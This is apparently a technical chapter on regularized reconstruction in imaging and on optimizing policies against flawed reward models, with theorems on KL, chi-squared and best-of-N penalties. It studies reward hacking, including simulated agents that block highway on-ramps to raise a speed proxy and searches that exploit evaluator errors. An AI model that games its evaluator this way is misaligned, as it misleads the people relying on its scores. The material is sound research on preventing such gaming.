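A generator G is a network that turns a short list of k numbers, z, into an image G(z) with N pixels, where N is much larger than k. In one common design, the generative adversarial network, G learns to produce images that a second network can't tell apart from the training examples. After training, random values of z give images that resemble those examples. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, keep G fixed and adjust z by gradient descent to minimize the misfit

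‖A G(z) − y‖²

The reconstruction is therefore always in G's range, the set of images G can produce. In the experiments, z had 20 entries for handwritten digit images of 784 pixels and 100 for color face photographs of 12,288 values.

Their theorem covers measurements that are random combinations of all the pixels, with Gaussian weights. For a generator built from piecewise linear units, it is enough to take a number of measurements proportional to

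k × (number of layers) × log N

With probability close to 1, the reconstruction x̂ then satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 6 × (distance from x to the range) + 3‖n‖ + 2ε

where ε is the amount by which gradient descent misses the best possible fit. A second version covers any generator whose output moves by at most L per unit change in z. If the search keeps the norm of z below r, about k·log(Lr/δ) measurements suffice, and the error bound grows by 2δ. In the experiments, the method needed five to ten times fewer measurements than Lasso, a standard method that assumes most coefficients are zero, to reach the same accuracy.

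So few measurements suffice because they only have to tell apart images in the range. Bora and colleagues call this the set-restricted eigenvalue condition. For any two images x₁ and x₂ in the range, it requires

‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − δ

with γ above zero. Consider again the device that reports only the sum of two pixels. If the generator produces only pairs of equal pixels, the condition holds, and a reading of 10 identifies (5, 5). If it produces only pairs that add up to 10, they all give the same reading and the condition fails.

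The error bound follows in a few steps. Let x̄ be the image in the range closest to the truth x. Since x̂ fits the data at least as well as x̄ does, up to ε, the noise-free measurements of x̂ and x̄ differ by at most twice the misfit of x̄, plus ε. That misfit comes from the noise and from the gap between x and x̄, which a random A at most doubles (with high probability). The condition then gives

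γ‖x̂ − x̄‖ ≤ 4‖x − x̄‖ + 2‖n‖ + ε + δ

Dividing by γ and adding the distance from x̄ to x completes the proof. With γ = 0.8, the factor on the distance to the range is 4/0.8 + 1 = 6.

If the truth is (9, 1), the equal-pixel generator still returns (5, 5). The error is about 5.7, which is the distance from the truth to the generator's range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, calls this distance the representation error. Since (5, 5) fits the reading perfectly, the data don't reveal the mistake. *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) warns that highly realistic generators can give plausible but wrong solutions in this way. Scanners don't measure random combinations of pixels, so for a real instrument the condition needs its own proof or test.

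A developer could likewise search a generator's outputs for the highest proxy score, as some methods for designing molecules do. If the evaluator's error never exceeds ε in the generator's range, the argument from the first section shows that the chosen output is at most 2ε worse than the best one in the range. Errors outside the range don't affect this bound. A low average error over random values of z is again not enough. The set-restricted condition has no useful counterpart here, because a single score can't distinguish all the members of a 20-dimensional family, but a developer who wants any good output doesn't need to distinguish them.

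### Training a critic to supply the penalty

In 2018 Lunz, Öktem and Schönlieb proposed the adversarial regularizer, a network Ψ that learns to give low values to good images and high values to bad ones. The good images may be clean scans, and the bad ones crude reconstructions obtained by inverting noisy data without a prior. The two collections need not show the same patients. Training maximizes

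(average of Ψ over bad images) − (average of Ψ over good images)

while discouraging slopes steeper than 1. For an ideal critic, this difference equals the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, which is the smallest average distance that the bad images would have to move for their distribution to match that of the good ones. The reconstruction then minimizes ‖A(x) − y‖² + αΨ(x).

Lunz and colleagues proved, under regularity assumptions, that moving every bad image a small step down the ideal critic's slope reduces the Wasserstein distance by the length of the step, the largest reduction possible for a movement of that length. The result applies only to the first step. After several steps, the images no longer resemble the bad images the critic was trained on, and its slope may point the wrong way.

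For example, suppose that in one dimension the good images all have x = 0 and the bad ones all have x = 4. Both Ψ(x) = |x| and Ψ(x) = x separate the collections by 4, the largest difference that the slope limit allows, so they do equally well in training. The first correctly has its minimum at 0, but the second keeps falling to the left of 0, where there were no training examples, so it gives −10 a better score than any good image.

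The theorem on strongly convex penalties from the previous section also covers a critic if its network is convex by construction and designers add a small multiple of the squared norm. The reconstruction then converges, as the noise vanishes, to the exact solution with the smallest penalty. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary critic, which is not convex.

A convex critic can still be wrong. Adding 0.05x² to Ψ(x) = x gives a strongly convex penalty with a single minimum at x = −10. If x is a null-space component, the reconstruction converges to x = −10, although every good image has x = 0. This error is larger than that of the crude reconstructions. Wolf, Fadili and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Physics Matters in PnP* that, for learned penalties in general, the regularization theorems give no guarantee about the true solution.

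This critic is a learned evaluator, and the reconstruction optimizes against it. The critic's error at −10 is a case of exploitation. To rule such cases out, the critic would have to rank images correctly wherever the data term allows the search to go, not only between the two training collections.

### Putting a denoiser inside the solver

Many classical solvers alternate between two steps. One improves the fit to the data, and the other, the proximal step, lowers the penalty without moving far from the current image. In 2013 Venkatakrishnan and colleagues replaced the proximal step with an existing denoiser, an approach now called plug-and-play. In the version that Tan, Mukherjee and Tang (2025), in *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers*, call proximal gradient descent, each new image is

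x_{k+1} = D(x_k − γAᵀ(Ax_k − y))

Here γ is the step size and D is typically a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. The same D can serve for deblurring, CT or MRI, because only A changes.

For a Gaussian prior we can work out the result exactly. If a single component x has prior variance 1 and the denoiser expects noise of variance σ², the best denoiser is D(z) = z/(1 + σ²). When the solver stops changing, x = D(x − γs(s·x − y)), where s is the singular value, and solving for x gives

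x = s·y / (s² + σ²/γ)

This is the Tikhonov filter with α = σ²/γ. The penalty strength α therefore depends on both the denoiser's noise setting σ and the solver's step size γ. In a classical method, the step size would affect only the speed of convergence.

If each complete step multiplies the distance between any two images by at most some factor c below 1, the solver converges to the same final image from any starting point. An error of size e in the denoiser can shift that image by up to e/(1 − c), which is 100 times the error when c = 0.99. Tan and colleagues list several weaker conditions, for example that the denoiser never increases the distance between two inputs, or that the part it removes can change only at a limited rate. Even an ideal denoiser can violate the first of these. If x is 1 or −1 with equal probability and σ² = 0.25, the denoiser with the smallest mean squared error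 is tanh(4z), which has a slope of 4 at z = 0.

Convergent regularization is also different from convergence of the solver. It requires the reconstruction to approach an exact solution as the noise in the data vanishes. As the noise vanishes, the denoiser must weaken at the right speed, as α did in the Tikhonov theorem. Schönlieb and Shumaylov present linear denoisers as a case where this convergence can be proved. For nonlinear denoisers, Wolf and colleagues report that the earlier theory assumed the denoiser brings images closer together, and that it identified the limit only for denoisers that behave essentially like proximal steps.

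Wolf and colleagues prove bounds on the distance to the true solution. They replace Aᵀ in the iteration with a matrix B, which should turn the measurement noise into the kind the denoiser learned to remove. Their bounds don't necessarily require the denoiser to bring images closer together, but they restrict how unevenly BA may treat different patterns. The choice of denoiser therefore depends on the instrument, which undercuts the main attraction of plug-and-play.

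The denoiser has to be accurate on the images that the solver passes through, which contain streaks or blur as well as Gaussian noise. Similarly, a search that follows an evaluator's gradient needs that gradient to be right at each intermediate candidate. A small error in the score doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. For example, the error 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

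### Sampling with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is in effect a family of denoisers for different noise levels. They are useful for sampling because of Tweedie's formula,

D_σ(z) = z + σ²∇log p_σ(z)

where p_σ is the distribution of the training images after adding noise of variance σ². The denoiser's correction therefore points toward more probable images. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in this direction while reducing σ. To reconstruct one, it also adds the gradient of the log-likelihood, which pulls the image toward the data.

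That second gradient is difficult because the exact likelihood of a half-denoised image is an average over all the clean images it could turn into. Common methods use the denoiser's single estimate instead. *MAP Estimation with Denoisers* (Pesme, Meanti and colleagues, 2025) points out that such approximations are hard to control and don't guarantee that the samples follow the true posterior. More elaborate samplers are exact only in a limit.

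*Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) proves what an exact sampler would achieve. It measures difficulty by the approximate covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius η that together contain all but a fraction δ of the prior's probability. If the number of random Gaussian measurements is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the covering number, posterior sampling recovers the truth to within a constant times the noise level. No algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer measurements. For an L-Lipschitz generator whose k-dimensional input z has norm at most r, the logarithm is about k·log(Lr/η), which agrees with the number of measurements that Bora and colleagues found.

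The result survives a wrong prior if the learned distribution P is close to the true distribution R in Wasserstein distance. Suppose that distance is ρ. Each true image can then be paired with an image from P so that the average gap is ρ, and by Markov's inequality at most a fraction δ of the pairs have a gap larger than ρ/δ. More generally, if the p-th root of the average p-th power of the gap is ρ, the threshold is

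ρ/δ^(1/p)

*Recovery Guarantees for Posterior Sampling of One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2026) uses this quantity as its effective mismatch. It covers instruments that record only whether each reading is positive or negative, which can be enough to recover an image's direction but not its size. The paper bounds the probability of an error slightly above 2η plus three times the effective mismatch.

Dividing by δ matters for rare cases. Suppose 1% of patients have a lesion of norm 1, and the learned prior is perfect except that it contains no lesions. The Wasserstein distance is an average gap, so it is only 0.01 even though the prior misses every lesion. If the guarantee must hold for all but 1% of patients (δ = 0.01), the theorem gives an effective mismatch of 0.01/0.01 = 1, the full size of the lesion. If the guarantee may fail for 10% of patients, the mismatch drops to 0.1, but those 10%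 can include everyone with a lesion.

The sampling theorem assumes an exact likelihood and an approximate prior. When a language model is optimized against a reward model, developers can compute the prior's probabilities exactly, but the likelihood is approximate because it comes from the evaluator. Robustness to errors in the prior therefore doesn't protect against errors in the score. That protection would require the score to be accurate on every output with nonzero probability under the reference policy, or at least on those that could gain substantial probability from the reweighting.

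### The most probable image and a typical one

Minimizing a penalized misfit gives the most probable point of the posterior, while a sampler gives a typical one. In high dimensions the two can be very different. For example, if a prior makes each of the 4,096 pixels of a 64 × 64 image an independent Gaussian with mean 0 (medium gray) and variance 1, the most probable image is uniformly gray. Its density is e²⁰⁴⁸ times that of a typical sample, yet samples never look like it, because many more images lie far from it than near it. The squared norm of a sample averages 4,096 and rarely differs from that by more than a few hundred, whereas the gray image has norm zero.

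Pesme and colleagues show when denoisers can find the most probable point. A denoiser with the smallest mean squared error returns an average over plausible clean images. When x is 1 or −1, for example, it returns 0 for a reading of 0, although x is never 0. They therefore mix the denoised image with the original input z,

x_{k+1} = (1 − a_k) D_{σ_k}(x_k) + a_k z

with a_k = 1/(k + 2) and σ_k² = τ/(k + 1), where τ sets the strength of the prior. If the logarithm of the prior is concave and its third derivative is bounded, the iterates converge to the exact proximal point, with an error roughly proportional to (log k)/k. A conventional solver can then use that point to find the most probable image. Concavity rules out priors with separate humps, and Pesme and colleagues acknowledge that many real distributions don't satisfy it. The Gaussian prior does, and for uninformative data the method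 correctly finds the gray image, which may be of no use to anyone.

The usual way to weaken a learned prior, tempering, raises a related problem. Tempering raises the density to a power below 1 and renormalizes it. With a power of 0.5, the variance of each pixel in the Gaussian example doubles. This is a modest change for a single pixel, but it raises the average squared norm of the image from 4,096 to 8,192, about 45 standard deviations above the original average. Almost no sample from the tempered prior would be a plausible sample from the original one. Wang and Bouman, who give the general form of this calculation, also tempered a diffusion prior trained on simulated black holes. As the power fell, the samples all moved to higher squared norms instead of becoming more varied.

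Wang and Bouman instead widen the prior in a specific direction that a scientist considers plausible, such as toward images with an extra bright spot near the black hole. The measurements can show whether the wider prior fits them better, but not whether the accompanying changes in the null space are right.

In the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the reference policy always has a power of 1, so lowering β strengthens the score without tempering the prior. The gap between probable and typical images still matters when a search looks for a single best candidate. An evaluator may have a tiny average error on samples from the prior and still be badly wrong at the prior's most probable point, since none of the samples lie near it. To be accurate on everything the prior can produce, an evaluator must also be accurate at such points.

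### Detail that the measurements barely record

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) show in *The troublesome kernel* that better training cannot remove every failure. Their theorems apply to any reconstruction method, learned or not. Let x be an image and d a detail in the null space, such as a small spot that the scanner can't register. The readings for x and x + d are identical, so a method that correctly shows the spot when it is there also shows it when it isn't. Gottschling and colleagues call this "detail transfer", and the false spot is a hallucination.

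If the detail is only close to the null space, the method has a second way to fail. Suppose it recovers both x and x + d to within an error e. Its outputs then differ by at least ‖d‖ − 2e while its inputs differ by ‖Ad‖, so somewhere between the two readings the output must change at least

(‖d‖ − 2e) / ‖Ad‖

times as fast as the data. For a detail of norm 1 that A shrinks a thousandfold, an error of 0.1 implies a factor of at least 800. A method that never amplified changes more than tenfold would produce nearly the same image in both cases, and would have to hallucinate the detail or miss it.

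Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the transfer with a network that reconstructs brain images from 20% of the usual MRI measurements. They trained it to recover an image with two artificial details added, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure. When they removed the figure from the brain image, the network inserted it anyway, but it did not insert the thumb when that was removed. The theorems explain this difference by how close each detail lies to the null space. The researchers also proved that an algorithm given information about the full set of possible images can compute networks that don't hallucinate on that set. A small error on a finite training set doesn't provide this information.

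*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) proves that if a method returns one image for each reading, its sensitivity to small changes in the reading must grow without limit as its outputs approach perfect realism and perfect agreement with the data. For example, if x is 1 or −1 and the reading is a noisy version of x, realistic outputs can only be 1 or −1, so the method has to jump from one to the other at some reading. A sampler, which draws its output at random, avoids the jump because its probability of returning 1 can change gradually with the reading.

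Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extend the theory to nonlinear instruments and to generative models that return several images. They define the feasible set as all realistic images that fit a reading to within the noise. If a method returns only images from this set, the false details can't be larger than the set's diameter. If the two pixels must add up to 10 and realistic pixels lie between 4 and 6, the feasible set runs from (4, 6) to (6, 4). Its diameter is about 2.8, and even the best single answer, (5, 5), can be wrong by 1.4. This limit holds only if the true image is in the set of realistic images, so it would fail for the pair (9, 1). Iagaru and colleagues estimate such diameters from sample images without knowing the true image for the reading. They also prove that a method will hallucinate small details if it is too stable,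 or if it fits the data and its outputs for a given reading are too similar.

The same conflict appears when an evaluator barely distinguishes a good output from a bad one. Suppose a valid proof scores only 0.001 higher than a fabricated one. To raise the valid proof's odds against the fabricated one tenfold, exp(0.001/β) in the posterior formula must equal 10, so β must be about 0.0004. At that β, scoring any other output 0.01 too high multiplies its probability by ten billion relative to correctly scored outputs. A larger β would limit the effect of such errors, but would leave the fabricated proof nearly as common, relative to the valid one, as before optimization.

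## Theorems on optimizing a flawed score under a penalty

When a search optimizes a policy, the quantity to regularize is the density ratio w(x) = π(x)/π₀(x), the factor by which an output has become more common. Before optimization, w is 1 for every output. Afterwards it varies, but its average under the reference policy is still 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1. If E₀ is an average under the reference policy, then

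E_π[r̂] = E₀[w·r̂]

and the same holds for the true score. Optimizing a policy is therefore a search for a function w, much as reconstruction is a search for an image, and we can calculate what the evaluator's errors do to the result.

### A Tikhonov penalty on the density ratio

The chi-squared divergence is E₀[(w − 1)²], the average squared distance between w and 1. Penalizing it is Tikhonov regularization with w as the unknown and 1 as the reference. The objective is

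E₀[w·r̂] − λ E₀[(w − 1)²]

where λ is the penalty strength. The score enters as a plain average, where a reconstruction problem would have a squared misfit. Let m be the average proxy score under the reference policy. Since w − 1 averages zero, subtracting m from every score doesn't change which w is best, and setting the derivative for each output to zero gives

w = 1 + (r̂ − m)/(2λ)

Under a KL penalty, the density ratio grows exponentially with the score, while here it grows only linearly. With β = 0.05, a one-point increase in score multiplies the ratio by about 500 million. With λ = 0.05, the same increase adds 10 to the ratio.

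Multiplying w − 1 by either score and averaging gives the two gains over the reference policy:

proxy gain = Var₀(r̂)/(2λ), true gain = Cov₀(r̂, r)/(2λ)

As λ falls, both grow at the same rate. If the proxy and the true score have a positive covariance under the reference policy, weakening the penalty keeps improving the true score while the formula for w holds. Over-optimization, the stage at which further optimization lowers the true score, can therefore begin only after the formula fails. It fails when λ drops below half the distance between m and the lowest score, because it would then give the lowest-scoring output a negative probability.

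After that, the optimum is w = max(0, (r̂ − ν)/(2λ)), with ν chosen to make w average 1. Huang and colleagues give this general form, and the covariance formula is a direct calculation from its unclipped part. In the three-output example from the first section, a rare output with a true score of only 0.4 had the highest proxy score. A chi-squared penalty gives these averages:

| Penalty strength λ | Probability of the rare output | Average proxy score | Average true score |
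|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.047 | 6% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The true score peaks at λ = 0.047, where the mediocre common output reaches zero probability. Up to that point, optimization mostly moves probability from this output to the good one. After it, the rare output can gain probability only by taking it from the good one. A KL penalty does worse on this example because it favors the rare output more strongly. Its best average true score over all β is about 0.82. If the evaluator had been right about the rare output, favoring that output less would have been a disadvantage.

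For language models, the calculation applies to each prompt separately, because a policy can choose its answers but not its prompts. The relevant covariance is between the evaluator's score and the true score across answers to the same prompt. If an evaluator gave higher scores on easy prompts but scored the answers to each prompt at random, its scores would correlate well with the true score over a whole data set, but optimizing against it would not improve the answers.

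### Matching the penalty to the error

The part of the proxy gain that comes from the evaluator's error e is E₀[(w − 1)e], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

exploitation ≤ s·√χ²

where s is the standard deviation of e under the reference policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This holds for every policy, however the developer found it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a close relative, with the root-mean-square error in place of s and √(1 + χ²) in place of √χ².

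The one-in-a-million output that the evaluator overrates by a full point shows how the penalties differ. Its error gives s = 0.001. Suppose optimization moves 10% of the probability onto it. The KL divergence is then

0.1·log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9·log(0.9) ≈ 1.06

which is modest, while the chi-squared divergence is about 0.1²/0.000001 = 10,000. The bound on exploitation is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the actual exploitation is also 0.1, since a tenth of the outputs now score a point too high. For comparison, best-of-7 sampling has nearly the same KL divergence, 1.09, but a chi-squared divergence of only 2.8.

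Other measures of distance need other assumptions about the error:

| Limit on the policy | What must hold for the error | Bound on exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Total-variation distance T | Size at most ε on every output | 2εT |
| Chi-squared divergence χ² | Standard deviation s under the reference policy | s·√χ² |
| KL divergence K | Tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s | s·√(2K) |
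| Density ratio at most M | Average size a under the reference policy | M·a |

The KL bound comes from the algebra of the first section. For any t > 0, the penalized average E_π[e] − K/t can't exceed log E₀[exp(t·e)]/t. If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the best t bounds E_π[e] by s·√(2K). This bound can fail for other errors, even when s is small. The rare overrated output has s = 0.001, which would give a bound of 0.0015, but the exploitation is 0.1 because the error is usually zero and occasionally enormous. The same algebra probably explains why the average proxy score tends to rise with the square root of the KL divergence during training. If proxy scores are roughly Gaussian under the reference policy, the KL-penalized optimum raises their average by about their standard deviation times √(2K).

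The cap on the density ratio requires the weakest assumption about the error. The overrated output contributes only one millionth to the average absolute error, so a policy with M = 100 can gain at most 0.0001 from it. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has such a cap. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs, ranked by score, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as common. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work in *New paper* (2015), using the example of a program told to make money on the stock market that might cause a crash because its goal doesn't include avoiding one. If the reference policy causes one crash in a million trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most one in ten thousand. But it also makes brilliant trades at most 100 times as common.

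All these conditions except the uniform bound concern the reference policy, and a developer can estimate averages from its samples. The conditions assume that those samples resemble the ones used to test the evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, stresses that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough once the policy has changed. The mix of prompts can change too. Tang and colleagues show that the factor √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers. If medical questions make up 1% of the prompts in the evaluator's training data but 20% of those in use, the factor for prompts is about 2.2, and the guarantee is less than half as strong before any tuning.

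Tang and colleagues also examine the effect of clipping in the KL penalty. Developers estimate the divergence from sampled answers and often clip each answer's log density ratio at a threshold τ to keep training stable. Clipping introduces an error that more samples don't remove. In the one-in-a-million example, the overrated output has a log-ratio of 11.5. With τ = 5, it enters the penalty as 5 and stays at 5 even if the policy makes the output more probable. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty on the outputs whose density ratios have grown the most.

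### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extends the chi-squared argument to agents that take many actions in sequence, such as a program that steers cars in simulated traffic. It considers pairs of a situation and an action instead of whole outputs. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it encounters each pair, with later steps counting for less. The paper assumes that the proxy and the true score are correlated (ρ > 0) under the reference policy's occupancy measure. It defines reward hacking as optimization that lowers the true score below the reference policy's, which is a stricter test than whether errors raised the proxy score.

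Let G be the proxy gain in units of the proxy's standard deviation. Their theorem is

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/ρ)·(G − √(1 − ρ²)·√χ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true score and χ² compares the two occupancy measures. To prove it, rescale both scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus ρ times the true score then has variance 1 − ρ². By Cauchy–Schwarz, no policy can raise the average of that difference by more than √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. It suggests subtracting √χ² from the proxy score, with a coefficient equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²).

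If the right-hand side is positive, the true score has improved. But for every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which the right-hand side isn't positive for any policy, even though some policy improves both scores. In one such case, part of the proxy's variation comes from a situation that the agent can't influence. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that does things the reference policy never does, because the density ratio is then infinite.

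Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true scores with the given correlation:

(true gain)/σ ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − G²)

The bound subtracts G² from the divergence because part of the change in the policy follows the proxy score, and the correlation already determines the true gain from that part. Only the rest of the change can reduce the true score by an unknown amount. For the unclipped chi-squared optimum, w − 1 is a multiple of r̂ − m, so the whole change follows the proxy score. The divergence then equals G², the last term vanishes, and the bound becomes the covariance formula.

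In the three-output example, ρ is 0.82. At λ = 0.047, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08, while the exact worst case is a gain of 0.13, which is also the actual gain. If all the probability moves to the rare output, the true score falls by 0.34. The theorem allows a loss of up to 0.38 there, while the exact worst case again equals the actual change.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulators and on a language model. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true score was based on commuting time. Without a penalty, the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. In the glucose simulator, which models patients with diabetes, the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin and the true score measured health. For the language model, a larger reward model served as the true score.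 These are the median true scores over five training runs, and higher is better:

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
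| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |

In the glucose simulator, the choice between penalizing changes in actions and changes in occupancy mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in such settings. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

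Each figure in the table is for the penalty strength that gave the best true score, which a developer wouldn't know. Liu and colleagues instead selected the assumed correlation by its worst-case score, and their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their method had better worst-case scores than the chi-squared penalty on occupancy. Part of the improvement came from more accurate density ratios. In a simulator, a second network has to estimate the density ratio by learning to tell the two policies' behavior apart. When Liu and colleagues trained this network longer, the older method also improved, and its agents visited fewer situations that the reference policy never reached.

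### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee in the KL row of the table requires an error with light tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−ct). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the guarantee fails if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any score level and any positive KL bound, some policy has an average proxy score above that level and a KL divergence below that bound.

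The construction raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t)·log(c/(t·P₀(r̂ > t)))

where P₀ is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. To raise the average by at least 10, a policy can give scores above a million a probability of one in 100,000. The KL divergence is then about 0.0003. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, so if the true score has light tails, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

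The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They think the failure is more likely when developers adjust β to keep the divergence near a target, because a policy can then raise its average score by making rare errors more extreme without increasing the KL divergence.

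A KL penalty can work very well when tails are light. If the true score and the error are independent, the factor exp(r̂/β) splits into exp(r/β) and exp(e/β). If both have finite averages, the penalized optimum changes the distribution of true scores exactly as if the evaluator had made no errors. For a Gaussian true score with variance 1, the average rises by 1/β, whatever the variance of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true score can grow without limit as β falls, if the true score has no upper limit. They prove a similar contrast for a search that keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true score grows without limit if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, but returns to the reference policy's average if the errors have much heavier tails than the true score.

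The independence assumption is difficult to weaken. Kwa and colleagues consider a Gaussian true score with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 if the true score lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error has light tails and averages zero at every true score. Yet a very high proxy score almost always comes from a true score between −1 and 1 plus a large error, because a true score that high is much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the average true score approaches 0 as the proxy-score threshold rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because true scores near 1 need the smallest error within that range to pass the threshold. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops helping.

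They also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly Gaussian, and so were the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. The result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than a Gaussian's.

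They also searched for strings that Starling scored as highly as possible, since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail. The best string scored about 2.2, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about exp(−1340). A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Best-of-N sampling would need about 1.7 million samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

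These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, but a stronger search might find more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues measured only the proxy score, and infer from it that the error probably has light tails too. Light tails don't rule out ordinary over-optimization, which other researchers had already observed in language models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true score depend on each other, so that optimizing for one harms the other. The three-output example has this kind of dependence. Its scores all lie between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails, but the evaluator makes its largest error on the worst output.

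### Best-of-N sampling and coverage

Best-of-N sampling has no explicit penalty, but N limits the density ratio w. If no two outputs have the same score, an output that outscores a fraction u of the reference policy's outputs has w = N·u^(N−1), which never exceeds N. This gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N and a chi-squared divergence of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about N/2 for large N. The KL divergence grows like log N, while the chi-squared bound on exploitation grows like √N.

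To measure what any method could achieve, Huang and colleagues compare it with a good policy π*. They define the coverage of π* as the average density ratio C = E_{π*}[π*/π₀], which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the reference policy. A high C means poor coverage, since π* then relies on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. If the evaluator's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is ε, then for any method there are scores and a policy π* for which the loss relative to π* is at least

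¼·ε·√C

provided that C is at least 16. The chi-squared penalty comes within a constant factor of this limit. The proof resembles the comparison argument for Tikhonov regularization. Let π be the penalized optimum and C_π its own average density ratio. Since π has the best penalized score, its average proxy score is at most λ(C − C_π) below that of π*. The evaluator may underrate π* by up to ε√C and overrate π by up to ε√C_π, and the second amount is at most λC_π + ε²/(4λ). Adding these up cancels C_π and leaves

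loss ≤ ε√C + λC + ε²/(4λ)

The penalty grows as π exploits the evaluator more, and it offsets all of the exploitation except the last term. With λ = ε/(2√C), the loss is at most 2ε√C. For ε = 0.001 and C = 100, no method can guarantee a loss below 0.0025, and the chi-squared penalty guarantees a loss of at most 0.02. The guarantee depends on ε and C, which a developer would have to estimate.

For best-of-N with scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove a bound that, apart from constants and logarithms, is

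C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks because more samples make it more likely that a good answer is among them. The second grows because the search finds more of the evaluator's errors. The best N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a loss of about C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). With the same ε and C, this loss is 0.046 at N ≈ 2,200, whereas ε√C is 0.01. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can't improve on the power ε^(2/3) in general. It reaches the better rate if π*/π₀ has a moderate upper bound, not just a moderate average.

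Their alternative draws N answers, uses them to estimate ν, and then accepts each answer from a second batch with probability proportional to max(0, (r̂ − ν)/(2λ)). The result approximates the chi-squared optimum without training. Once N is large enough, more samples improve the approximation without weakening the penalty. The same procedure would be impractical for a KL penalty, because the number of samples needed can grow like exp(1/β) instead of 1/λ. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a KL penalty can also miss the ε√C guarantee whatever the value of β.

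They compared their method, at the penalty strength that worked best, with best-of-8,192 sampling on the language model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while their method left it about the same, with a gain of 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N gained 13.1% and their method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. They attribute the small differences to the tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong. The best policy then chooses among the correct answers in proportion to their reference probabilities, so its density ratio is the same for all of them and best-of-N is already close to optimal.

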